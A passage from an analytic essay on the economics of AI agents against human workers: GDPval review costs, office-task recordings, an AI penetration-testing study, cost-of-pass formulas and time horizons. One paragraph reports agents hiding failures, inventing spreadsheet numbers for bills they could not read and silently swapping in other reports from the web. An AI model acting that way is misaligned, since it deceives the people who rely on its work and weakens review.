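With GPT-5, one try saves $54 per task. If q is the 18% of outputs rated bad or catastrophic, and the reviewer misses one in ten of them, the saving is gone once an undetected error costs about $3,400, a little over nine times the price of the task. For catastrophic errors alone, about 3% of GPT-5's losses, the threshold is about $30,000. A wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, both among the examples given by Patwardhan and colleagues, could cost far more than that, while an awkward paragraph in a job advertisement would cost almost nothing.

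People also make mistakes that nobody catches, but GDPval treats the expert's own work as always acceptable. The comparison should therefore count only the errors that using the model adds. Recordings of agents doing office tasks suggest that such mistakes may be harder to spot in a model's work.

### Freelancers and agents on the same tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 people and four agents working on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The tasks included matching invoices and designing a company's landing page. Three freelancers from Upwork, an online marketplace, worked on each task with whatever software they liked, including AI tools. Programs checked the results at several points in each task, so unfinished work could earn partial credit.

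The agents sometimes concealed their failures. One couldn't read scanned bills, so it put plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet without mentioning this. Another had trouble with the company reports it was given and used different ones from the web. In data analysis, 37.5% of the agents' cases had calculation errors, which Wang and colleagues describe as hard to detect. A reviewer who looked only at the finished spreadsheet might well accept such work.

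People charged $24.79 per task on average. The open-source agent OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. People's average success rate was 84.6%, well above that of either version. Dividing price by success rate only approximates the cost-of-pass, because the success rates include partial credit.

| Worker | Price per task | Success rate | Price per success | Price with review and redoing |
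|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | $24.79 | 84.6% | $29.30 | $24.79 |
| OpenHands with GPT-4o | $0.94 | 34.5% | $2.72 | $23.08 |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | $2.39 | 50.3% | $4.75 | $20.62 |

The agents are 26 and 10 times cheaper than people per attempt, and 11 and 6 times cheaper per success. Their true price per success is probably higher, since they often completed only some steps of a task.

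The last column applies GDPval's formula for one try, assuming that review costs 24% of the human price, as in GDPval, and that a person's work is always acceptable. The column is only an illustration, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure a separate price for review. Under these assumptions, the agents' large price advantage shrinks to savings of 7% and 17%. The more expensive agent saves more overall, because its higher success rate avoids human work worth more than the extra $1.45 it costs.

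### Tasks that both sides completed

The agents took 88.6% less time than people over all tasks. Runs that failed early don't explain this difference, because the agents still took 88.3% less time when Wang and colleagues compared only the tasks that both people and agents completed successfully.

The restricted figure measures only how much faster an agent is when it succeeds. It leaves out the tasks that were too hard for the agent and the time it spent failing at them. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes for an easy task and 240 for a hard one, while an agent finishes the easy task in 10 minutes and fails at the hard one after 30. On the easy task, the only one both complete, the agent takes 83% less time. But someone who tries the agent first on both tasks and then does the hard one alone spends 280 minutes instead of 300, a saving of 7% before counting any time spent checking the agent's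 work.

The four real agents had an average success rate of 47.3%. Dividing time by success rate, for both agents and people, roughly corrects for failed attempts. On this measure, the agents needed about 80% less time per success, which makes them about five times as fast as people instead of nearly nine. This is still a large advantage, but it applies only where a failed attempt can be replaced by a successful one, so tasks on which every attempt fails still need a person.

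### People who used AI for the whole job

In the recordings, about a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it. People who had AI do the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug its output.

That slowdown is weak evidence. About 12 of the 48 workflows used AI, and three quarters of those used it only for particular steps, so the slowdown seems to come from about three people. Wang and colleagues also suspect that less skilled workers were more likely to hand over the whole task, and these workers might have been slow without AI too.

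Delegating steps may also be the better approach because a person can do the steps that the agent can't. In GDPval's formulas, the expert either accepts the output or redoes the whole task. In one data analysis task, the agent Manus failed because it couldn't get to the files it needed. When a person first collected the files, Manus completed the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than a person needed alone. A buyer who knows where an agent gets stuck can avoid both the failed run and most of the redoing.

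### Results since GPT-5

GDPval scores rose quickly after the original paper. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, discusses a 70.9% win rate against professionals, apparently for GPT-5.2. In a 2026 conference poster on *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues report a win-or-tie rate of roughly 74% for the top model.

If we use 74% in the formula and keep GPT-5's other figures, one try takes 219 minutes and costs $181, which makes the expert about 1.8 times as fast at half the cost. Unlimited tries would make the expert 2.6 times as fast. Even a model that never failed could not make the expert more than 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review. At this level of quality, shortening the review would help more than making the model faster.

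An agent's running time could matter more if newer agents work for longer. If each attempt took an hour, one try with a 74% win rate would take 274 minutes from start to finish. The expert would be busy for only 214 of those minutes and could do other work while the agent ran, so human labour wouldn't change.

Later results are harder to compare with human performance. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, its adaptation of the GDPval tasks. Elo ratings are based on pairwise comparisons, and on the usual scale a model rated 45 points lower wins about 44% of comparisons with the higher-rated one. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have stopped too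 early, as the agents writing research papers did.

In November 2026, OpenAI evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer projects. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor and generated 22% fewer output tokens. This comparison with an earlier model doesn't show how often experts prefer Astra's work to a professional's.

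Scores are much lower when models have to find the relevant information themselves. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. Its tasks have a default limit of eight hours, and one requires finding the facts of a company takeover among about 2,000 files. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. GDPx tasks are graded pass or fail, whereas GDPval graders choose the better of two pieces of work, so the gap between 12% and 74% doesn't measure how much harder the GDPx tasks are. The gap still suggests that GDPval's savings apply mainly to work that somebody has already specified well.

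### Has review become faster?

GDPval measured how long graders took, but Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that a professional would need the same time to check a model's work on the job. Wang and colleagues recorded people actually working with AI, but they report the effect on total time, not the minutes spent on review. The newer scores measure the quality of the work, not the effort of checking it, so it is still unknown whether experts now need more or less than 109 minutes.

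Better models could shorten review, since clean work is quicker to read and a reviewer who has seen few errors may check less. But they could also lengthen it if their remaining errors are harder to find. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on AA-Briefcase, a test built from emails, meeting transcripts and other files from projects lasting several weeks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would notice only by combining several sources. A reviewer may have to repeat much of the research to find such omissions.

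A study could measure this by giving professionals a model's work without a human version beside it and telling them they will be responsible for whatever they accept. It would record how long they take to review the work, how often they reject it and how long each repair takes. Other experts, given much more time, would then search the accepted work for errors. Running the same procedure on human work would show how much of the review time and how many of the missed errors come from using AI.

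## Penetration testing: an agent's hourly bill against a salary

In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into a client's network with permission and report the weaknesses they find. A reported weakness usually either exists or doesn't, so good results are easier to count than in most office work. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, set professionals and AI agents to work on the same real network. They report that one agent cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the $18 covers only model calls, and the $60 only a salary. The agent that came second in the study cost $59 an hour.

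### The test

The target was a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals took part, and several had found serious flaws in widely used software. Each received a flat $2,000 and had access for four days. They were told to work for at least 10 hours, though the paper later describes 10 hours as the maximum.

Lin and colleagues built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor model starts sub-agents for separate jobs and another module checks findings before submitting them. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other, called the mixed version here, used several models in turn as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only findings from the first 10 hours counted.

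Existing agents had the same 10 hours but didn't use the full time. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent, a research agent, in just under two hours. Three others found nothing, two of them because they refused the task. When the supervisor in ARTEMIS signals that it is finished, the software summarises its progress and starts a new session, so ARTEMIS was the only agent compared with people over equal elapsed time.

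### Scoring and ranking

Each valid finding earns points for severity and for technical complexity. A critical weakness earns 8 points for severity, a high one 5, a medium one 3, a low one 2 and an informational one 1. The complexity score uses two ratings from 1 to 10, D for how hard the weakness is to detect and E for how hard it is to exploit. A participant who demonstrates the weakness's real impact gets D + E, while one who only confirms its presence gets D − 0.2E.

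| Rank of 15 | Participant | Submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best person | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed version | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best person | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring person | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

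The mixed version's high rank doesn't depend much on the formula. It would be second on severity alone, and third on either complexity or the number of valid findings. But a single run is weak evidence of its usual score. Lin and colleagues designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring, and an unrestricted gift from OpenAI helped fund the work. According to an appendix, they designed a second version of the software after comparing the agent with one of the participants. If the scored runs used that version, ARTEMIS had an advantage that the people didn't.

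Ten hours is also short for this work, since most penetration tests last one to two weeks. People kept submitting findings throughout, so a longer test could change the ranking. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show who would escape detection.

### From a salary to an hourly cost

The $60 comes from the job site Indeed, which gives an average US salary of $125,034 for penetration testers. Dividing that by 2,080 hours (52 weeks of 40 hours) gives $60.11. This is similar to the official median wage for information security analysts, a closely related occupation, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* puts at $62.11 an hour in May 2025. The best-paid tenth of those analysts earned more than $199,850 a year, or $96 an hour, and some of the study's participants may well earn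 that much.

An employer pays more than the wage. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), professional and related workers in private firms cost an average of $72.99 per hour worked in March 2026, of which $50.53 was wages. Multiplying a tester's hourly wage of $60.11 by the ratio of those figures, 1.44, gives about $87. That seems about right, since private-sector workers at the 90th wage percentile earned $60.39 and cost their employers $89.70.

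Paid leave accounts for part of the difference. It adds 13% to wages in this group, which implies that a tester works about 1,830 of the 2,080 paid hours. The salary alone therefore comes to $68 per hour worked. Insurance, retirement contributions, payroll taxes and extra pay such as bonuses make up the rest.

The $87 still leaves out equipment, office space, managers and the time testers spend training, writing proposals and waiting for the next client. If tests took up a hypothetical 70% of their working hours, each hour of testing would cost $124.

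A contractor's fee has to cover all of this and a profit. QinetiQ (2024), a British defence company, lists £1,112 a day for a penetration tester and £1,287 for a team leader in the year to March 2026. Another supplier's rate card for the UK government, *G Cloud 14* (2026), lists £1,200 to £1,300 for an eight-hour day. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, £1,200 a day is $195 an hour. Individual contractors cost much less. IT Jobs Watch's *Penetration Tester Contract Job Trends* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of £534 a day in the UK, or about $87 an hour. US fees seem high too, since IBM's *Appendix C.1 SIN 54151HACS CyberSecurity Labor Rates and Descriptions* (2020) lists a rate for federal buyers of $126.68 an hour for a security analyst with five years' experience.

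| Basis for the person's price | Price per hour | Saving with GPT-5 version | Saving with mixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary over 2,080 hours | $60 | 70% | 2% |
| Employer's cost | $87 | 79% | 32% |
| Employer's cost with 30% of hours not spent on tests | $124 | 85% | 52% |
| UK firm's fee | $195 | 91% | 70% |

The study's participants received about $200 an hour if they worked for 10 hours, close to the UK firms' fees. The published comparison uses the lowest human price in the table, less than a third of what Lin and colleagues paid. The GPT-5 version is much cheaper than a human at either price, but the mixed version saves a meaningful amount only at the higher one.

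### What an agent's hour contains

The GPT-5 version cost $291.47 and the mixed version $944.07. Lin and colleagues divide both bills by 16 hours of elapsed time, which gives $18.21 and $59 an hour. But ARTEMIS ran an average of 2.82 sub-agents at once, and as many as eight. Ten hours of elapsed time therefore included roughly 28 hours of sub-agent work, and the GPT-5 version cost about $6.50 per hour of that work. These estimates are approximate because the average is over the supervisor's steps, not over minutes.

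Matching people and ARTEMIS on 10 hours of total labour time would have stopped the agent after about three and a half hours. That rule would be harsh, because running jobs in parallel is one of the agent's advantages. One of the best human testers noted a promising lead and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS could start a sub-agent on each lead immediately. The human testers' hours weren't all labour either, as some started automated scans and came back later for the results.

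An agent's hourly rate also depends on how fast the model provider's servers run. If they ran at half the speed, the rate would halve, but the test would cost the same. Running more sub-agents at once would raise the hourly rate, even if the test cost no more.

Lin and colleagues also convert the rates into annual costs of $37,876 and $122,720, based on a 40-hour week. An agent can work around the clock, and the GPT-5 version would then cost about $160,000 a year, which is more than the tester's salary but covers over four times as many hours. A client who wants one network tested needs to know what the test costs and what it finds.

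### Cost per valid finding

The paper's appendix marks every submission as valid, invalid or a duplicate, so we can calculate the cost per valid finding. The ten people submitted 71 findings, 69 of them valid, an average of 6.9 per person. The table assumes that each person worked for 10 hours and that the agents' costs accrued evenly over their 16 hours, so the 10 scored hours account for 10/16 of the bill.

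| Worker and price | Cost of 10 hours | Cost per valid finding | Cost per point scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $182 | $30 | $3.40 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed version | $590 | $66 | $6.20 |
| Average person, salary only | $601 | $87 | $9.80 |
| Average person, employer's cost | $868 | $126 | $14.20 |
| Average person, study's payment | $2,000 | $290 | $32.70 |

Both versions are cheaper than the average person at every price used for human labor. But the mixed version loses its advantage over a person priced at salary alone if all 16 hours of its bill are counted. Its cost per valid finding then rises to $105, above the person's $87, while the GPT-5 version's rises to $49. People's hours are also uncertain, and the winner did a lot of preparation before the recorded session began.

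Findings also vary in how much they cover. The GPT-5 version reported the same kind of weakness on two similar devices as two separate findings, while the mixed version grouped several systems into one finding. The cost per point corrects for some differences in importance, but splitting a finding in two also raises the score.

An agent that finds weaknesses cheaply can still miss critical ones. Eight of the ten people found a critical weakness that required a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handles badly. Modern browsers wouldn't open an older device's web page, so no person reported the device's weakness, but both versions of ARTEMIS found it. Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. This suggests the agent often fails to notice weaknesses it could exploit, but a client can't give such hints without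 already knowing where to look.

How much a second tester adds depends on how much their findings overlap with the first tester's. The ten people's 69 valid findings covered 49 different weaknesses, most of them each found by only one or two people. Hiring all ten cost $20,000, or $408 per weakness. Ten runs of ARTEMIS would cost far less, but the study doesn't show how many new weaknesses each run would add, and findings from repeated runs of one agent may overlap more than those from ten people.

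### The person watching the agent

The agent's bill covers only model calls, not the people who supervised it. A member of the research team watched the agents constantly, ready to stop them, while someone from the IT department monitored the network. It is reassuring that none of the agents left the permitted area, but one study without an accident is weak evidence that an agent can safely be left alone on a network people depend on.

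If a professional at $87 an hour watched the GPT-5 version full-time, the pair would cost $105 an hour, more than the professional alone. The agent saves money per hour only if the professional watches it for less than about 47 minutes of each hour. For the mixed version, the limit is 19 minutes, or about one minute if the professional is priced at $60 an hour, which counts salary only.

The study's watchers were computer science students, who presumably cost less than $87 an hour. One person might also be able to watch several agents. Human testers on a live network need some oversight too, so a fair comparison would add only the extra supervision the agent needs.

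### False reports

Invalid reports don't lower a participant's score, but the client still has to check them. Of the GPT-5 version's 11 submissions, four were wrong and one was a duplicate. The mixed version had two wrong submissions out of 11, and the ten people together had one wrong submission and one duplicate out of 71. The client has to check 1.83 reports per valid finding from the GPT-5 version, 1.22 from the mixed version and 1.03 from people.

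As with the office tasks in GDPval, review can cost more than the agent. Suppose each report takes an hour to check, at $87.

| Worker | Cost per valid finding before checks | With one-hour checks |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | $30 | $190 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed version | $66 | $172 |
| Average person, employer's cost | $126 | $215 |

The GPT-5 version is the cheapest until a check takes more than about 40 minutes, when the mixed version becomes cheaper. The GPT-5 version becomes more expensive than people at about 80 minutes, and the mixed version does at about three and a half hours. Lin and colleagues didn't report how long checks took. Someone who knows the network could dismiss some false reports in minutes, so the agents may keep most of their cost advantage.

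### Who pays for building the agent

The $291.47 excludes the work of designing and testing ARTEMIS. Lin and colleagues have published the code, so another user can avoid most of that cost but still has to set the system up and adapt it. For a company building its own agent, the cost per test depends on how many tests it runs. If development took 2,000 hours at $87 an hour, an invented figure, it would add $1,740 to each of 100 tests but only $17 to each of 10,000. With 100 tests, even the GPT-5 version would cost about $1,900 per test before supervision and checking, nearly as much as the $2,000 each professional received.

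## People of different skill and wage on one cost–accuracy frontier

The price of a penetration tester ranged from $60 to $195 an hour depending on what it included, while the tester's skill stayed the same. In most work, skill varies too. People who charge more are often faster or more accurate, so a correct answer from them can cost less despite the higher hourly rate. Comparing several kinds of people with an AI system therefore requires a price that takes accuracy into account. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes one.

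### The price of one correct answer

The cost-of-pass of a problem is v = C/R, where C is the cost of one attempt and R is the probability that the attempt is correct. If attempts are independent, the first correct answer takes 1/R attempts on average, so v is its expected cost. A model that never solves the problem has an infinite cost-of-pass.

For each problem, Erol and colleagues take the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models and a qualified human expert, then average these over a set of problems. They assume that the expert is almost always right, so the expert's cost-of-pass is the wage multiplied by the time. They estimate this cost from published times and rates, using the upper end of each range, rather than hiring experts to measure it.

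| Problems | Time per problem, and whose | Hourly pay, and whose | Price per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 2–3 seconds, a target for schoolchildren | $10–20, data-entry freelancers | $0.01–0.02 |
| BBQ (questions about social bias) | 24 seconds, crowd workers | $15, the same crowd workers | $0.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.7 minutes, crowd workers | $33–55, mathematics tutors | $2–3.50 |
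| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 12 minutes, a contest's time limit | $35–60, competition tutors | $7–12 |
| AIME 2024 (a harder competition) | 12 minutes, the contest's time limit | $45–100, test-preparation tutors | $9–20 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 35 minutes, skilled non-experts | $100, experts in the field | $58 |

Only the BBQ price is based on the time and pay of the same people. The GPQA price combines an expert's wage with the time non-experts needed. An expert who took 12 minutes would cost $20 rather than $58. The AIME time is how long contestants get per problem, whether or not they solve it.

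Making o3-mini available alongside the expert cut the average cost of a correct AIME answer from $20 to $2.03, and making o1 available cut the cost on GPQA from $58 to $8.07. Small, cheap models did best on addition, while reasoning models did best on competition mathematics despite their higher prices. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest cost halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME. Taking a majority vote among three or four answers didn't lower the cost on any of the six sets.

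Most of the $2.03 is still human pay. The figure is consistent with o3-mini failing all eight attempts at three of the 30 problems. Paying an expert $20 for each of those three would average $2.00 over all 30, leaving about 3 cents per problem for the model. The average cost therefore depends mainly on how many problems the model never solved and what a person charges to solve them.

Eight attempts are too few to establish that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. At 2 cents per attempt, its true cost-of-pass would be 40 cents, but the calculation would use the $20 cost of an expert instead. Erol and colleagues also call experts fully essential on four of the six problem sets, but a set needs only one problem that no model solved to get that label.

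### A novice, an expert and two models

The same formula works for any number of people. In an invented example, a novice earns $20 an hour, takes 15 minutes and is right 50% of the time. An expert earns $150 an hour, takes 6 minutes and is right 95% of the time. A cheap model costs $0.50 and is right 10% of the time. A better model, released later, costs $3 and is right 60% of the time.

| Option | Cost per attempt | Accuracy | Cost-of-pass | Cost-of-pass with a $3 check |
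|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | $0.50 | 10% | $5.00 | $35.00 |
| Better model | $3.00 | 60% | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Novice | $5.00 | 50% | $10.00 | $16.00 |
| Expert | $15.00 | 95% | $15.79 | $18.95 |

The cost–accuracy frontier is the set of options that no other option beats on both cost per attempt and accuracy. Before the better model comes out, the cheap model, the novice and the expert are all on the frontier, because each step up in price brings higher accuracy. The better model is cheaper and more accurate than the novice, so the novice drops off. The expert remains as the only option that reaches 95% accuracy, and the cheap model remains as the least expensive.

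The frontier doesn't rank the remaining options. Cost-of-pass does, but it is $5 for both models, although one needs ten attempts on average and the other fewer than two. Any cost for checking each answer makes the model that needs ten attempts more expensive than the other. At $3 per check, it becomes the most expensive option, because the buyer pays for an average of ten checks per correct answer.

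For a check, $3 is a reasonable price. *ExpertQA* (2023) is a set of questions that specialists wrote in their own fields. Participants took 13.83 minutes on average to annotate one question and its answer, which comes to $3.46 at their basic pay of $15 an hour.

The assumption that attempts are independent is especially doubtful for people. A novice who has just got a problem wrong will often make the same mistake again, so the $10 figure applies only to a buyer who can keep hiring new novices. Even new novices may not help, because some problems may be too hard for all of them. If half the problems are, and checking is free, the buyer does best by trying one novice on each problem and passing the failures to experts. This costs $5 + 0.5 × $15.79 = $12.89 per correct answer, which is still cheaper than using experts from the start.

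Recent models have greatly extended the low-cost end of the frontier. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right 82.5% of the time, for less than $0.25 per task, on work comparable to what online study participants do. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right 78% of the time for $0.03. Over 100 tasks, switching from Flash Lite to either of the other models would add 4.5 correct answers for up to $22, or nearly $5 each. Hiring a person would be a cheaper way to raise accuracy if they could correctly redo the tasks Flash Lite got wrong for less than that each, and if somebody can tell which answers are wrong.

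### When nobody can check the answer

For $5, the cheap model produces ten answers, nine of them wrong on average, so the set is worth very little to a buyer who can't identify any correct ones.

To demonstrate the problem, Erol and colleagues set up a model to guess at random on multiple-choice questions. On GPQA, its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for o1 and an expert together. By this measure, the guesser was the best option by a factor of nearly 40,000. They suggest excluding such systems, requiring several correct answers in a row, or charging for failed attempts.

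The main idea of *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) is also to charge for failures. The paper adds the cost of an attempt, C, to the expected cost of a mistake, L(1 − R), where R is the probability of a correct answer and L is what the buyer would pay to avoid one error. The total is C + L(1 − R), leaving out the paper's further charges for delay and for declining to answer. This formula suits work where the buyer uses the first answer without checking it.

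In the invented example, before the better model comes out, the cheap model is the best choice if an error costs less than $11.25. The novice is best between $11.25 and about $22, and the expert is best above that. Once the better model is available, the novice is never the best choice. The cheap model is best below $5, the better model between $5 and about $34, and the expert above that.

Many real errors cost more than $34. Zellinger and Thomson use malpractice payouts to estimate that a wrong medical diagnosis costs a doctor about $333. At that price, the expected total cost is about $32 for the expert, $136 for the better model, $172 for the novice and $300 for the cheap model. The $333 estimate is probably too low for a comparison that includes costs to patients, because it leaves out harm that never leads to a lawsuit.

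### Newcomers and maintainers

Groups of people can differ much more in performance than in wages. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares METR staff who maintain one of its code repositories with outside contractors who were new to the code, using several real issues from that repository. Maintainers scored the contractors' work, giving 1 if it was ready to use and 0.25 if it needed minor changes first.

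| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9-2 (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, which no ordinary difference in pay would offset. On issue 1, a maintainer at $150 an hour would cost $12.50 and a contractor at $50 an hour would cost $67.50. The maintainer's figure leaves out the time spent learning the code, but a company that already employs the maintainer has already paid for that.

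A model's apparent level also depends on which group of people it is compared with. o3's horizon of about 110 minutes is based mostly on contractors' times. If maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast on every task, it would shrink to between 6 and 22 minutes. The true shift is probably smaller, because METR designed its main tasks to need little background knowledge. METR also notes that its contractors are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times and therefore the horizon.

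Contractors' times predicted the success of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on these issues better than maintainers' times did. For example, maintainers needed less than five minutes for issue 11, which required simple comments in ten Python files, but the models never fully succeeded in about 30 runs. These results support METR's comparison of time horizons to a newcomer's work, but they come from only a handful of issues and models from 2024.

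Whether a model saves time also depends on who would otherwise do the work. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score a submission, and contractors took 8. By the GDPval threshold (review time divided by the person's own time), even a free and instant model must succeed more than 70% of the time to save a maintainer time on a five-minute fix. For the contractor who needed 81 minutes, the threshold is 10%. The maintainer's threshold may be lower in practice, because easy issues were quicker to score. Contractors were also less consistent reviewers, with score correlations of 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers.

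A second comparison in the same paper shows that the choice of reference group can change a trend as well as a level. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, comes with estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors tried four issues with estimates below 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two issues with estimates of one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, which was within the estimated range.

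| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.8 |

Underestimated times on easy issues mostly lower the measured horizons of weaker models, which solve few harder issues. This makes later progress look faster, and horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The two sets also contain different tasks, so differences between the people who supplied the times don't explain the whole gap. If one group were slower than another by the same factor on every task, all horizons would change by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. METR found its results largely robust when it used only the fastest or only the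 slowest person's time on each task.

### Who counts as an expert

The label "expert" covers a wide range of training and pay. *ExpertQA* recruited 484 people from 26 countries through a crowdsourcing platform. It required formal education and at least three years of work in the field, and paid $15 an hour. The experts who wrote and checked questions for GPQA earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, the 13.83 minutes for one *ExpertQA* annotation would cost about $23 instead of $3.46.

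*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI systems on computational biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Its human participants needed a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, plus at least a year of laboratory experience and two years of Python. They received $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours. This fixes the price of a finished task in advance but makes an hourly wage almost meaningless, since someone who used the full five hours earned $40 an hour and someone who finished in one hour earned $200.

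Qualified experts can also make mistakes, so assuming they are always right understates their cost-of-pass. If experts answered 80% of GPQA questions correctly, their cost-of-pass at Erol and colleagues' price would rise from $58 to $72.50. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic figure would require a study that measures people's success rates and labour costs together.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, including any recruitment methods that could bias the sample. To calculate a cost-of-pass, readers would also need the participants' pay, hours and success rates.

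### The same skill at a lower wage

Erol and colleagues repeated their calculation with Indian pay rates, keeping the same times and the assumption of near-perfect accuracy. The table shows the average cost of a correct answer from an expert alone, and the lowest average cost when one model is also available.

| Problems | Expert alone, US | With best model, US | Expert alone, India | With best model, India |
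|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | $20 | $2.03 | $4.55 | $0.49 |
| GPQA Diamond | $58 | $8.07 | $29.17 | $4.13 |
| MATH-500 | $12 | $0.21 | $2.73 | $0.06 |
| GSM8K | $3.50 | $0.11 | $0.56 | $0.02 |

Model prices are the same in both countries, but the total cost of using a model is also lower where wages are lower, because people still solve the problems that the model can't. Lower wages make a model's failures less expensive, so cheap models that fail more often become more attractive.

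On GPQA, the cheaper model per correct answer depends on whether experts receive US or Indian pay. With US pay, o1 costs $8.07 per correct answer and o3-mini $8.18. With Indian pay, o1 costs $4.24 and o3-mini $4.13. o1 appears to have solved one more of the 128 questions than o3-mini, but it cost about 34 cents more per question. That extra expense is worthwhile only if an expert's answer costs more than about $44. These differences are small enough to be sampling noise, but the same reasoning would apply to larger ones.

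In the invented example, the novice returns to the frontier at any wage below $12 an hour, because an attempt then costs less than the better model's $3. An expert who charged $30 an hour or less would remove the better model from the frontier. A claim that a model is cheaper than people should therefore state the place as well as the date it applies to. A lower wage elsewhere matters only if the buyer can hire there, which may be impossible for work that needs a local licence or access to confidential data.

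### One person's accuracy with another person's wage

Accuracy, speed and wage have to come from the same people, because mixing them describes a worker nobody can hire. The invented expert's cost-of-pass is $15.79. Combining the expert's accuracy and speed with the novice's wage lowers it to $2.11, less than half the price of either model, which makes people look far too cheap. Combining the expert's accuracy and wage with the novice's 15 minutes raises it to $39.47, which makes people look far too expensive. Erol and colleagues' GPQA price has this second problem.

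Averaging costs across participants can hide the same mistake. If half the people in a study are novices and half are experts, an attempt costs $10 on average. Dividing that $10 by the experts' 95% accuracy gives $10.53 per correct answer, a third less than a correct answer from an expert actually costs. ARC Prize's launch table had a similar problem, listing about $17 per puzzle beside a panel's perfect score.

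The full price of the best person's work includes paid preparation and the work of the other people who attempted the task. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the human baseline. A buyer who doesn't know beforehand which expert will do best has to pay all of them. Each of the 24 experts also spent 4 to 16 hours on paid reading about the field before starting, which would cost $600 to $2,400 per person at $150 an hour.

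## Which comparison answers which question

After pricing a person's time correctly, researchers still have to reduce two score curves to a figure that readers can use, and the choice of figure can change whether the agent or the person looks better. The options that METR reviews all start from s_A(x), the agent's score with budget x, and s_H(x), the person's score with the same budget. The inverse of either curve, s⁻¹(s), gives the smallest budget that reaches score s.

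### One pair of curves

In an invented example, a person speeds up a program by 1% for every $2,500 spent, so x dollars buys a speedup of s_H(x) = x/2,500 per cent. An agent speeds it up by s_A(x) = 2(1 − e^(−x/1,000)) per cent, which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 2%.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score at equal expenditure | Both scores with the same budget | $1,000: agent 1.26%, person 0.4%. $10,000: agent 2%, person 4% |
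| Human-equivalent time | Hours a person needs to match the agent's score | 21 hours for $1,000 spent on the agent |
| Cost ratio at a fixed score | Person's cost divided by agent's cost | 3.6 for a 1% gain, undefined for 3% |
| Expenditure horizon | Largest budget at which the agent at least matches the person | $4,965 |
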